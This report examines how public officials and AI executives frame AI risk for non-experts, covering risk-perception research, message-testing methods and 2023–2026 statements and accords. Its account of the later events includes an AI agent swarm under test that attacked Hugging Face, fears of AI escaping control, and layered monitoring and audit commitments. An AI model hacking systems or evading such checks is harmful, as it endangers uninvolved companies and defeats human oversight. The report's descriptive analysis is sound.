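# How public officials and AI executives communicate AI risk to non-expert audiences

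## What is AI risk communication, and how do non-experts judge a risk they cannot check?

Risk communication means telling people about a possible harm in order to inform them, change their view or prompt them to act. Governments and companies do this for floods, vaccines, cigarettes and chemical plants, and since the 1970s psychologists have studied how audiences respond. AI risk communication is the same practice applied to artificial intelligence. Public officials and heads of AI companies tell non-experts that AI could take their jobs, harm their children or help someone build a weapon. Some also talk about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future.

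Crisis communication is what an organisation or government says during and after a harmful event. For example, in March 2023 a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI took the chatbot offline, then published an account of the fault and of the payment details that might have leaked. The statement that many prominent AI scientists signed that May was risk communication, because the disaster it warned of had not happened. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, quotes the statement in its introduction: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".

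Before an AI system has caused harm, a speaker can only argue about what might happen. After an incident, the speaker has damage to describe, and people want to know whether it affected them and who is to blame. Crisis-response theory deals with how to answer those questions.

The US National Academy of Sciences defines risk communication more demandingly, as an exchange of information and opinion among individuals, groups and institutions. (The definition appears in *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a review posted on the Effective Altruism Forum.) By that standard, a keynote speech or an essay on a company website is at most half of risk communication, because the audience has no part in the exchange beyond receiving the message.

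### Speakers, audiences and aims

The main speakers are the heads of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Presidents, ministers, legislators and regulators also speak about AI risk. Their audiences include voters, workers, parents and people who use chatbots. A legislator who has never trained a model is a non-expert too. These audiences differ in what they can do about a risk. A parent can change the settings on a phone and a legislator can write a bill, but most people can do nothing directly about how a company trains its next model.

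A message can have four aims: to inform people, so that they understand the risk and can make up their own minds; to persuade them of a view; to mobilise them to act, for example by phoning a legislator; or to reassure them.

A message can achieve one of these aims but fail at another. A woman who hears an accurate account of AI and employment may conclude that her own job is safe for a decade and go back to work, in which case the message has informed her but not mobilised her. Persuasion requires only a change of opinion, which a poll can detect. Mobilisation requires action, and people agree with far more causes than they act on. It usually also requires salience, meaning that people rank the issue high among the problems they think important. Many people tell pollsters that AI worries them but consider it much less important than paying the rent. Reassurance succeeds when worry falls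 to the level that the danger warrants, so if the speaker has misjudged the danger, a more effective message does more harm.

Speakers often leave the aim vague or mislabel it. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature* warns that "inform people about AI risk" is too broad a goal to guide anyone, and suggests that a better goal is to inform people in order to motivate them to choose careers in reducing AI risk. This is more specific, but it is a recruitment goal, and its success would show up in job applications regardless of what people had learned.

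In *Public Sensemaking of Risk and Threat*, a Washington State University training video for people who advise farmers, Kirkpatrick separates informing from persuading and urges advisers to be open about what they do and don't know. But on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, Kirkpatrick tells them to acknowledge the worry as valid and then help the audience "persuade themselves" that it does not affect them, on the grounds that the probability is extremely low and their susceptibility is zero. This may be a sensible way to keep a conversation about choosing a tractor on topic, but it presents reassurance as information. Experts dispute the question, and nobody has evidence that the audience's susceptibility is zero.

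### What makes AI hard to talk about

The worst kinds of AI catastrophe have never happened, so nobody can work out their probability from past frequency, as an insurer can with house fires. This also makes the risk harder for ordinary people to judge. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a European food-safety report, cites evidence that people do not take an annual risk of one in a million very seriously, while most find an annual risk of death of one in a thousand unacceptable. To compare AI with these levels, someone has to estimate its risk, and the available figures for human extinction are personal judgements that neither the listener nor the person giving them can really check.

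The experts also disagree in public. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 272 of them, who each picked the three of 24 kinds of AI risk that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, picked by 26.8%, followed by concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Random picking would have given each risk 12.5%. Nearly three-quarters of the experts left out even the most common choice. Some of this disagreement is only about priorities, since an expert who left out cyberattacks may still think them serious.

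Experts disagree more deeply about existential risk, because they differ on whether the danger is real. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that many AI experts have had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety, and that those who know them least are also the least worried. A survey taken at one moment can't show whether knowing less about safety makes experts less worried or whether experts who already worry are more likely to read the safety literature.

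The harms also differ in when they might occur. Near-term harms, which people already experience or expect soon, include job loss and harm to children. Loss of human control over AI has no known date and may never happen. A leader who discusses both in one interview is describing different dangers with different remedies, and the listener has to work out which one "AI risk" refers to.

AI risk is unusual in that the companies generating it also warn the public about it. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature* reproduces a list, drawn up for climate change, of the roles people play in a dispute over risk: those who bear the risk, their advocates, those who generate it, those who research it, those who arbitrate and those who inform the public. In the climate case, an oil company, a university climatologist and a newspaper have separate roles. A frontier AI developer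 has three, because it generates the risk, employs many of the people who research it, and has a chief executive who discusses it on television. Listeners can take the executive's warning as expert testimony, because few people know the technology better, or as advertising for a powerful product. Source-credibility theory, the study of how audiences weigh a speaker's expertise and trustworthiness, was developed for problems like this.

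### Dread, unfamiliarity and lack of control

In *Perception of risk*, Slovic (1987) assumed that those who promote and regulate safety need to understand how people think about risk, and that well-intended policies may fail without that understanding. His psychometric approach uses rating scales to find out which features of a hazard make it feel risky.

The founding study, which Slovic published in 1978 with Baruch Fischhoff, Sarah Lichtenstein and others, drew on members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands. They judged 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated it with 83 Americans whom they recruited online in 2013. Participants rated every item on nine seven-point scales:

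- whether people take on the risk voluntarily
- whether death would be immediate or delayed
- how precisely the people exposed know the risk
- how precisely science knows it
- whether personal skill or diligence can prevent the harm
- whether the risk is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers at once
- whether people can think about it calmly or feel dread in the gut
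- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

In the original work, ratings for catastrophic, fatal and gut-wrenching went together, and the researchers named that cluster dread. Ratings for new, involuntary, delayed and poorly understood formed another cluster, the unknown. The two clusters help explain judgements that casualty figures don't. The 2013 participants rated nuclear power riskier than motor vehicles, with averages of 64 and 50 on a scale where the least risky item scores 10, although cars kill and injure far more people every year. Fox-Glassman and Weber also found that dread mattered more than it had in 1978, and that involuntariness and lack of control now contributed more to it.

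The dread factor has replicated better than the unknown factor. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including artificial intelligence. One main dimension, close to the old dread factor, correlated at 0.82 with how risky people found each item. The second dimension did not properly reproduce the unknown factor, since newness, for instance, was tied at least as closely to the first dimension. So it would be rash to assume that AI frightens people simply because it is new.

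Scenarios of AI catastrophe should score very high on these scales. Ordinary people did not choose the risk, they cannot protect themselves from it by being careful, and it would kill in large numbers. A chatbot that drafts emails should score near the bottom because it is voluntary, familiar and apparently harmless. The scales start to fit poorly because the term "AI" covers both. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies and concluded that the public encounters AI as many separate applications, and that attitudes depend heavily on the field of use. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, which applies the psychometric approach to AI, acknowledges that people may not see AI as a hazard at all. The classic scales are also about death. Participants in the "risk" half of the replication were told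 to consider the risk of dying, which excludes harms such as losing a job or being fooled by a fake video.

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) adapted the approach to avoid some of these problems in a German study, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. They asked 1,100 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to each rate 15 of 71 short scenarios, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". On a scale from −100 to +100, the average risk rating was 34.7 among the public and 19.3 among the experts. The average benefit rating was −5.2 among the public and 15.3 among the experts. The public also thought AI was more likely to destroy humanity or escape human control than the experts did.

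Members of the public who rated AI as riskier also rated it as less useful, with a correlation of −0.64. The correlation was weaker among the experts, at −0.30. In their overall judgement of AI, the public gave benefits about twice as much weight as risks, and the experts gave them about three times as much. Speakers who say that AI is both enormously useful and enormously dangerous, as many executives do, are therefore asking lay listeners to separate two judgements they tend to link. The expert results deserve some caution because Brauner and colleagues recruited the sample through their own networks and by emailing researchers, most of it was German, and 11 of the 119 experts claimed only basic knowledge of AI.

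### Hazard plus outrage

Peter Sandman, an American risk-communication consultant, defines risk as hazard plus outrage in his book *Responding to Community Outrage* (1993). Hazard is how much harm something is likely to do. Outrage is how upset it is likely to make people, and it depends on factors such as trust, control, fairness and whether the people in charge treat others courteously. Sandman holds that the two barely correlate. When hazard is low and outrage is high, he writes, the public is concerned and the experts are apathetic.

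Sandman derives his advice from this. If hazard is high and outrage is low, the speaker should alert people. If hazard is low and outrage is high, the speaker should calm them, mainly by listening and admitting faults. If both are high, the speaker should help people who are rightly upset to cope. Sandman calls this crisis communication, a slightly different use of the term from the one above. If both are moderate, ordinary conversation is enough.

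The outrage half applies very well to AI. A few companies that nobody voted for make the decisions, and the people who might lose their jobs mostly don't own shares in those companies. These grievances don't depend on whether AI will ever kill anyone, so a leader who responds to them with statistics about safety tests doesn't address them.

Sandman's advice is hard to apply to advanced AI because a speaker has to know how large the hazard is before choosing between "watch out" and "calm down", and the size of the hazard is disputed. An executive who believes extinction is a real possibility and an official who thinks it is science fiction could both follow the advice faithfully and tell the same audience opposite things.

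### Mental models

The mental-models method starts from what people already believe. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman described it in a 2002 book, *Risk Communication: A Mental Models Approach*. It runs in five steps:

1. Researchers work with specialists to draw an expert model, a diagram of the factors that raise or lower the risk, with arrows for what affects what.
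2. They interview a small number of lay people, starting with an open request such as "tell me about this risk" and following up on whatever comes, so as not to plant ideas.
3. They turn the beliefs they heard into a questionnaire and give it to a larger sample, to learn how common each belief is.
4. They compare lay beliefs with the expert model and draft a message about the gaps and errors that bear on decisions people actually face.
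5. They test the draft on readers, revise it and test again.

The group also studied radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. Radon decays within days once no more gets in, but the group found that some householders believed it contaminates a building for good, so they saw no point in fixing the problem. Another warning about lung cancer would not have corrected that belief.

Something close to this is feasible for present-day AI. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) reports how 960 Americans responded to scenarios based on real incidents, and compares their responses with a catalogue of known AI failures. The respondents raised a wider range of risks than earlier research had suggested. But people could be competent users of the tools and still not know about harmful ways in which companies develop them, a gap that communicators can address.

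For existential risk, the method stalls at step one, because the experts who split over their top three concerns would not draw the same diagram, and those who doubt the danger might decline to draw one. Whoever picks the experts therefore decides what counts as a public misunderstanding. Step four is also difficult, because it depends on the listener having a decision to make. The householder can install a fan, but it is much less clear what someone who has just learned about loss of control over AI can do.

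### Social amplification

All three accounts so far concern the individual listener. The social amplification of risk, a framework that Roger Kasperson, Slovic and others proposed in 1988, describes how a message can change before it reaches that listener. News of a hazard passes through scientists, agencies, reporters, campaigners and friends, and each can strengthen or weaken it. The public response then has further effects, such as lost sales, lawsuits and new laws. The standard example is the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, which caused no immediate deaths but had an enormous effect on the American nuclear industry.

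Brauner and colleagues cite two analyses of press coverage of AI. One found more positive than negative coverage in three decades of *New York Times* articles, and the other found that headlines grew more negative after the launch of ChatGPT. They also cite an argument by Neri and Cozman (2019) that experts amplify existential risk in particular, and that awareness of it may come more from what experts say than from actual incidents. In *Communicating and Perceiving Risks of Artificial Intelligence as an Emerging Technology*, Schwarz and Faj describe pressure in the opposite direction from influential people in business and politics who have an interest in promoting the technology.

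Neri and Cozman are probably right about where the idea came from, but their point settles less than it seems to, because a warning about an event that has never happened can only come from talk. The word "amplification" also suggests that public alarm has departed from the true level of risk. After Three Mile Island, researchers could at least compare the public's reaction with the measured release of radiation. No such measurement exists for extinction by AI, so researchers can use the framework to trace who passed a warning on, and with what emphasis, but not to judge whether the resulting level of alarm is too high.

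### How researchers test a message

Much less research exists on messages about AI than on people's opinions of it. Of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed, nearly 60% relied on surveys and only 12.4% on survey experiments. Almost none covered artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. Their search ended in March 2025, so the review misses the most recent work. Most of the evidence on how a given message affects people comes from four methods.

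In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different messages and compare their answers. One group might read a warning about jobs, another a warning about extinction and a third a text about gardening, then everyone answers the same question about regulation. Because the groups were assigned at random, a difference between them larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the text. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two percentages is about four points, so detecting small effects requires large samples. This method gives the best evidence of cause and effect, but participants read a message they might have scrolled past at home, and they see no opposing reply. Researchers also can't tell whether the effect lasted unless they survey the participants again weeks later.

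MaxDiff, short for maximum difference scaling, ranks messages against one another. Participants see four or five messages from a longer list, pick the most and least compelling, then repeat this with other sets. In the simplest scoring, a message that appeared 300 times and was picked as most compelling 120 times and least compelling 30 times scores (120 − 30) / 300, or 0.3. Forcing people to choose separates the messages more clearly than an ordinary rating scale, on which people often call everything "fairly convincing". But the scores are only relative, so the best of twenty weak messages still ranks first. The messages people call compelling also may not be the ones that change their minds, especially if they already agreed with them.

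In a dial test, members of a focus group turn a dial as they watch a speech or an advertisement, up when they like what they hear and down when they don't. Software averages the responses and draws a moving line under the video. A campaign might see the line drop at the word "extinction" and rise when the speaker mentions children. A questionnaire at the end would not locate these reactions as precisely, and a moderator can ask the group about them afterward. The groups are small and rarely represent the public. Because the dial measures liking, a good warning may score poorly if it is unpleasant to hear. Some of the movement will also be a reaction to the speaker's appearance.

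A before-and-after survey asks the public the same question before and after an event, such as a president's speech on AI. Researchers may return to the same people, which shows who changed their minds, or draw a fresh sample each time, which shows only the overall shift. Both designs reflect how people encounter a speech in ordinary life, including that most never hear it. But neither design can isolate the cause of a change. If a large employer announces layoffs in the same week, researchers can't tell how much of the shift in opinion came from the speech and how much from the layoffs. A comparison group that missed the speech helps, but people who follow political speeches differ from people who don't. For example, they would probably have heard about the layoffs sooner.

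## What have officials and AI executives told the public?

Since 2023, officials and AI executives have sent the public four kinds of message about AI risk. In a warning, the speaker describes a harm and asks someone to prevent it. In a reassurance, the speaker says that the danger is small or that someone has it under control. In a promise of benefit, the speaker emphasizes cures, growth and new inventions. In a national-race message, the speaker says the main danger is that another country, nearly always China, will get ahead. Most speeches combine at least two of these, and the same person may stress a different one from year to year.

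### Warnings in 2023, opportunity in 2025

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He asked Congress to create an agency to license the most capable models. Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement on extinction risk, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no date or probability and proposed no specific measures, which made it easy for people who agreed on little else to sign.

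In November 2023, Britain hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

JD Vance, the US vice-president, took a very different tone at a later summit in the same series, in Paris in February 2025. Governments had met at Bletchley fifteen months earlier to discuss safety, but Vance treated talk of safety as an obstacle. He told ministers and executives that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

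Altman's tone softened over the same period. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025), part of a scorecard from a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, collects his statements. In 2015 he said AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", and in 2023 he spoke of "lights out for all of us". By 2025 he expected the arrival of superintelligence to feel "impressive but manageable", partly because society adapts quickly.

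In May 2025, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Few warnings from AI executives are this specific. He gave a size and a deadline for a harm that people understand, so anyone will be able to check the forecast in 2030.

### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei published three essays on AI risk and policy between January and September 2026. In the first, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) previewed, he wrote of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would damage civilisation unless people intervened quickly and intelligently. He counted AI companies among the risks. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he used a comparison that readers can follow without any knowledge of computing, likening political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in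 *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree.

Rival companies and two governments responded to the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The essay starts with the benefits of AI. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He then lists the risks: AI systems could escape human control, attackers could use them to break into computers or make biological weapons, and AI could cause severe economic disruption. He then writes, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

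Amodei gives two reasons for taking a harder position. The first is that AI has begun to help build its successors, which speeds up progress and could outpace people's ability to understand and control these systems. The second is an incident earlier in 2026, when a swarm of AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei concedes that the attack injured nobody and did little economic damage, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

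Events could confirm that forecast but not disprove it, even though it has a date. Amodei wrote that a swarm "could be capable" of this, so if September 2027 passes without a giant botnet, he can reply that the capability existed but wasn't used.

He thinks the pause that campaigners asked for in 2023 made little sense at the time, because nobody could say what researchers would do with the extra months. He compares studying the models of that period to learn about dangerous behaviour to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, so he now thinks an extra year or two would be worthwhile.

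The plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic commits to doing on its own. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. They will need government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei adds that "pacing" does not mean halting training or technical progress, and that progress will still seem fast. A lay reader can't learn from the three steps how much slower AI progress would be.

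News reports changed the message. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* described the incident as an agent misbehaving in "a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face", and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* called it an "OpenAI-Hugging Face experiment". Both descriptions make Hugging Face a partner when it was the victim. Amodei's own label, "the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident", makes this mistake easy to make. The mistake weakens the warning, because an experiment that went wrong sounds much less alarming than software breaking into an uninvolved company. Kasperson and Slovic's framework predicts that this kind of weakening can happen between a source and its audience.

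### The replies

Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would also bring in outside evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from public release.

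Musk's addition undoes most of his endorsement. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test OpenAI was running, so withholding a model from customers would not have prevented it. The heads of rival companies had agreed that a slowdown was desirable, and two of them had promised to let evaluators in, but someone who read only the three-word reply would reasonably think they had agreed to slow down.

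President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes his reply as "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's essay an attempt to "curb China's AI development". The newspaper had some grounds for this. Amodei had written that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, and he backed limits on selling advanced chips to China, as *The Indian Express* reported. His warning therefore also contains a national-race message, though he treats the rivalry with China as a limit on how far America can slow down, while Trump treats it as a reason not to slow down at all.

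### Two days at the United Nations

On 22 September 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. He said America was leading China "by a lot" and would keep it that way. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* also records his promise not to "stifle growth" of a technology he said would outdo the Industrial Revolution. He offered some reassurance that the government would "watch it closely through the Department of Justice", but did not explain what the department would look for.

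The next day the Security Council heard from Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Altman was blunter than he had been in 2025. "We could lose control of the future to AI," he told the council, according to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026), which has the fullest set of quotations. He also worried that AI would concentrate power in too few hands. He argued that governments answerable to their people, not "labs in San Francisco alone", had to make the most important decisions.

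But he also offered reassurance. He described OpenAI's course as a "middle path" between blind optimism and "doomerism". Zee News' *'Too powerful, too intimidating'* reports his claim that companies had slowed down voluntarily before and would again. He complained that people building AI had said things "so dystopian that they sound like the plot of bad science-fiction movies". His own remarks in 2015 and 2023 fit that description fairly well.

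Amodei told the council that badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". He promised that Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make each release safe, then explained why that wouldn't be enough, since the problem is bigger than any one company. His requests were modest by comparison with the danger he described:

- narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons
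- ways for states to test the most capable models and verify one another's commitments
- common standards for testing whether models might escape control or help people do harm
- a system for telling other countries about serious AI incidents

Delangue disagreed with Altman and Amodei about tone. *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that he objected to "fear-based narratives" and to the science-fiction imagery that had surrounded the attack on his company. He thought the biggest risk was unequal access to powerful AI, both between attackers and defenders and between a few companies and everyone else. He recommended addressing it with open-source models, which his company is in the business of hosting. Altman and Amodei also had commercial interests in what they told the council. A listener at home would have needed to know a fair amount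 about the industry to recognize these interests.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI and does not sell AI models, called the dangers "real and imminent". He also used part of his time to criticize the message that nations are in a race over AI. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* quotes him telling citizens and governments not to accept companies' claim that competition leaves them no choice, and saying that "the race is not a law of nature; it is the product of choices". Altman had conceded nearly the same point about companies. Neither explained how to deal with a government that prefers to race.

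Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, responded for the United States. According to the summary in Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* (2026), he stressed growth, scientific discovery and competitiveness, and urged governments not to create international bodies that could hold back innovation. He also pointed to American work on model testing and cybersecurity.

### The White House Accord

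A week later, on 29 September, Trump met about two dozen technology leaders at the White House and published a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six executives who signed it were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Amodei, Musk and OpenAI president Greg Brockman. The heads of Microsoft, AMD and Palantir attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

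The signers agreed to four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, with particular attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

The Accord is reassuring as a public message, and Zuckerberg posted that it "should give people more confidence" that the technology "will work as intended". It commits each company to ensuring that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The public would also learn something unwelcome from that commitment, since companies don't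 usually promise this sort of thing unless it has been happening.

Nobody can enforce the Accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". It sets up no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could pass different tests and both claim compliance. None of the four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings. The public would have to take the companies' word that the checks had gone well, even though the checks are meant in large part to reduce distrust of the companies.

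The participants then described the agreement differently in public. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump's leadership. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Basu (2026) reports both remarks in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, along with Huang's statement that "safety is how trust is earned". Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. The agreement's text supports either reading, because the signers allow that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

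On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* prints the order's text and describes the change as an attempt to improve the technology's poor public image. The order's stated purpose, to reflect the "limitless opportunities" that AI creates for Americans, promises only benefits.

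The new name creates a practical problem for anyone trying to warn people. Trump's order applies "super intelligence" to everything that American law already calls artificial intelligence, which is roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. That includes spam filters. Many of the gravest warnings concern superintelligence in its usual sense, which may not exist yet. When a scientist tells an American audience that superintelligence could be catastrophic, they may now think she means ordinary software.

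### A more hopeful essay in November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) changed his emphasis. He objects to picturing AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, and that the right choices can make it "very small". He still wants to slow development, but he calls stopping or pausing it infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

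This time he addresses legislators. He wants a law built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. He also says the Accord recommended steps similar to his own first one. That overstates the similarity, because the Accord calls for an outside auditor but does not mention employee-like access.

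The second essay gives general readers a clearer reason to think that action is worthwhile, but that reason is disputed. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that good practice can make the risk small. He also thinks Amodei has to take this position because no other would justify Anthropic's strategy of building the technology to set a good example. The complaint is fair about the opening argument, where Amodei shows that careful developers face less risk than careless ones and then moves quickly to calling the risk "very small".

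### Four texts compared

The table breaks down one text of each type under the same headings. The text for the national race is the passage of Trump's General Assembly speech that Arab News quoted.

| | Warning: Amodei, September essay | Reassurance: White House Accord | Promise of benefit: order on "Super Intelligence" | National race: Trump at the General Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm named | Loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism, economic disruption; in detail, a botnet across the internet | Models that hack; cyber, biological and chemical threats | None in its statement of purpose | Global control of AI; by implication, losing the lead over China |
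| Time given | 6 to 12 months for the botnet | None | Now: a "new era" has begun | Now: America is ahead |
| Likelihood given | "Could"; no figure for the botnet | None | None; benefits stated as fact | None |
| Who is responsible | Every frontier developer, then governments | Each company, for its own technology | American innovators, who get the credit | The US government |
| Action asked for | Embedded evaluators, shared limits on pace, talks with rival states | Four layers of controls and audits | Federal agencies change their vocabulary | Encourage AI; refuse international control |

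Amodei is the only one of the four to give a date for a harm. None of them gives a numerical probability for any danger, and research on how people read words like "could" suggests that listeners will assume very different probabilities. The harms are also mostly remote from daily life. Job loss, which most listeners would expect to face well before a botnet or a biological weapon, appears only in Amodei's list, as economic disruption.

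Every action in the bottom row is for a company or a government to take. A worried nurse who read all four texts would find nothing to do, except perhaps to infer from Amodei's that she should want her government to legislate. This doesn't make the texts failures, since some were aimed at executives and diplomats, but it means they can inform or reassure a general audience much more easily than they can prompt it to act.

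### What companies put in their documents

A speech commits a company to very little, so it is useful to know what large companies acknowledge in their formal documents. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland, examined 539 documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. The sample was the top 100 by market value and a random 100 from the next 900. The documents include an annual report from every company, as well as other published material on AI. A language model coded the relevant passages against 24 kinds of AI risk, and people reviewed every classification. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it didn't describe a response.

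Even so, 32% of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk. For the 1,000 largest, the estimate is 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 54% to 70%. The interval is wide because a random sample of 100 companies represents the 900 outside the top 100. Together, the two figures imply that roughly 65% of those 900 acknowledged no AI risk, about twice the share in the top 100.

Companies that acknowledged risks mostly named familiar ones. Discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, loss of privacy and the devaluing of human creativity made up more than half of all acknowledgements. Almost no company's documents mentioned the concentration of power among those who control AI, or competition at the expense of safety, though experts in a companion survey had judged both to be among the most severe risks. Two of the industry's best-known speakers have discussed these risks in public.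 Altman raised the concentration of power at the Security Council, and Amodei has written for years about competition that compromises safety.

The speeches and the documents mostly come from different companies, so they don't show that executives warn the public about risks they hide from investors. Saeri and colleagues sampled companies by market value, which excludes private developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The most comparable companies in their sample are the listed developers of general-purpose AI. Of these, 85% acknowledged discrimination and only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the problem of AI pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. The searches took place in January and February 2026, months before the September Accord, in which Google, Meta and Nvidia joined in promising to monitor the alignment of frontier models, so the same search today might well find more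 companies acknowledging misalignment.

Saeri and colleagues note that a company may manage a risk without disclosing it in a report, or disclose it without managing it. Annual reports also have a different purpose from speeches. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), a study of the annual filings that American listed companies must make, found that the companies disclosed AI risks increasingly often but wrote mainly about legal and competitive ones, which are dangers to the company and its shareholders. An executive speaking at the United Nations is talking about dangers to everyone else, which most companies are not required to put in writing.

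Disclosure rules can change what companies do as well as what they publish. Saeri and colleagues cite evidence that when Britain made listed companies report their greenhouse-gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers. The researchers propose that every large company report on a standard set of AI risks, plus further risks that depend on its sector and its role in building or using AI.

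Anthropic has come closest to putting its leader's warnings into a formal document. In its share prospectus, which leaked in September, the company told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Basu notes that the same document set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. A company about to sell shares has a strong legal motive to list every danger it can think of, since investors may sue over one it left out. The prospectus is therefore weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is, though it does show that the company tells investors much the same thing as Amodei tells the public.

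## Which ways of framing AI risk change people's minds?

A frame is the aspect of an issue that a message emphasizes most. Amodei's main example of AI risk changed from lost office jobs in 2025 to a swarm of AI agents in 2026. People who want the public to take AI risk seriously disagree about which kind of example leaders should use.

Some critics object to extinction talk on principle. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how public debate handles catastrophic risks, reports that the editors of *Nature* urged readers in 2023 to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A House of Lords committee thought that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it didn't rule out a catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which cites the committee,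 adds that neither the existential frame nor the immediate one deals adequately with harms in poorer countries.

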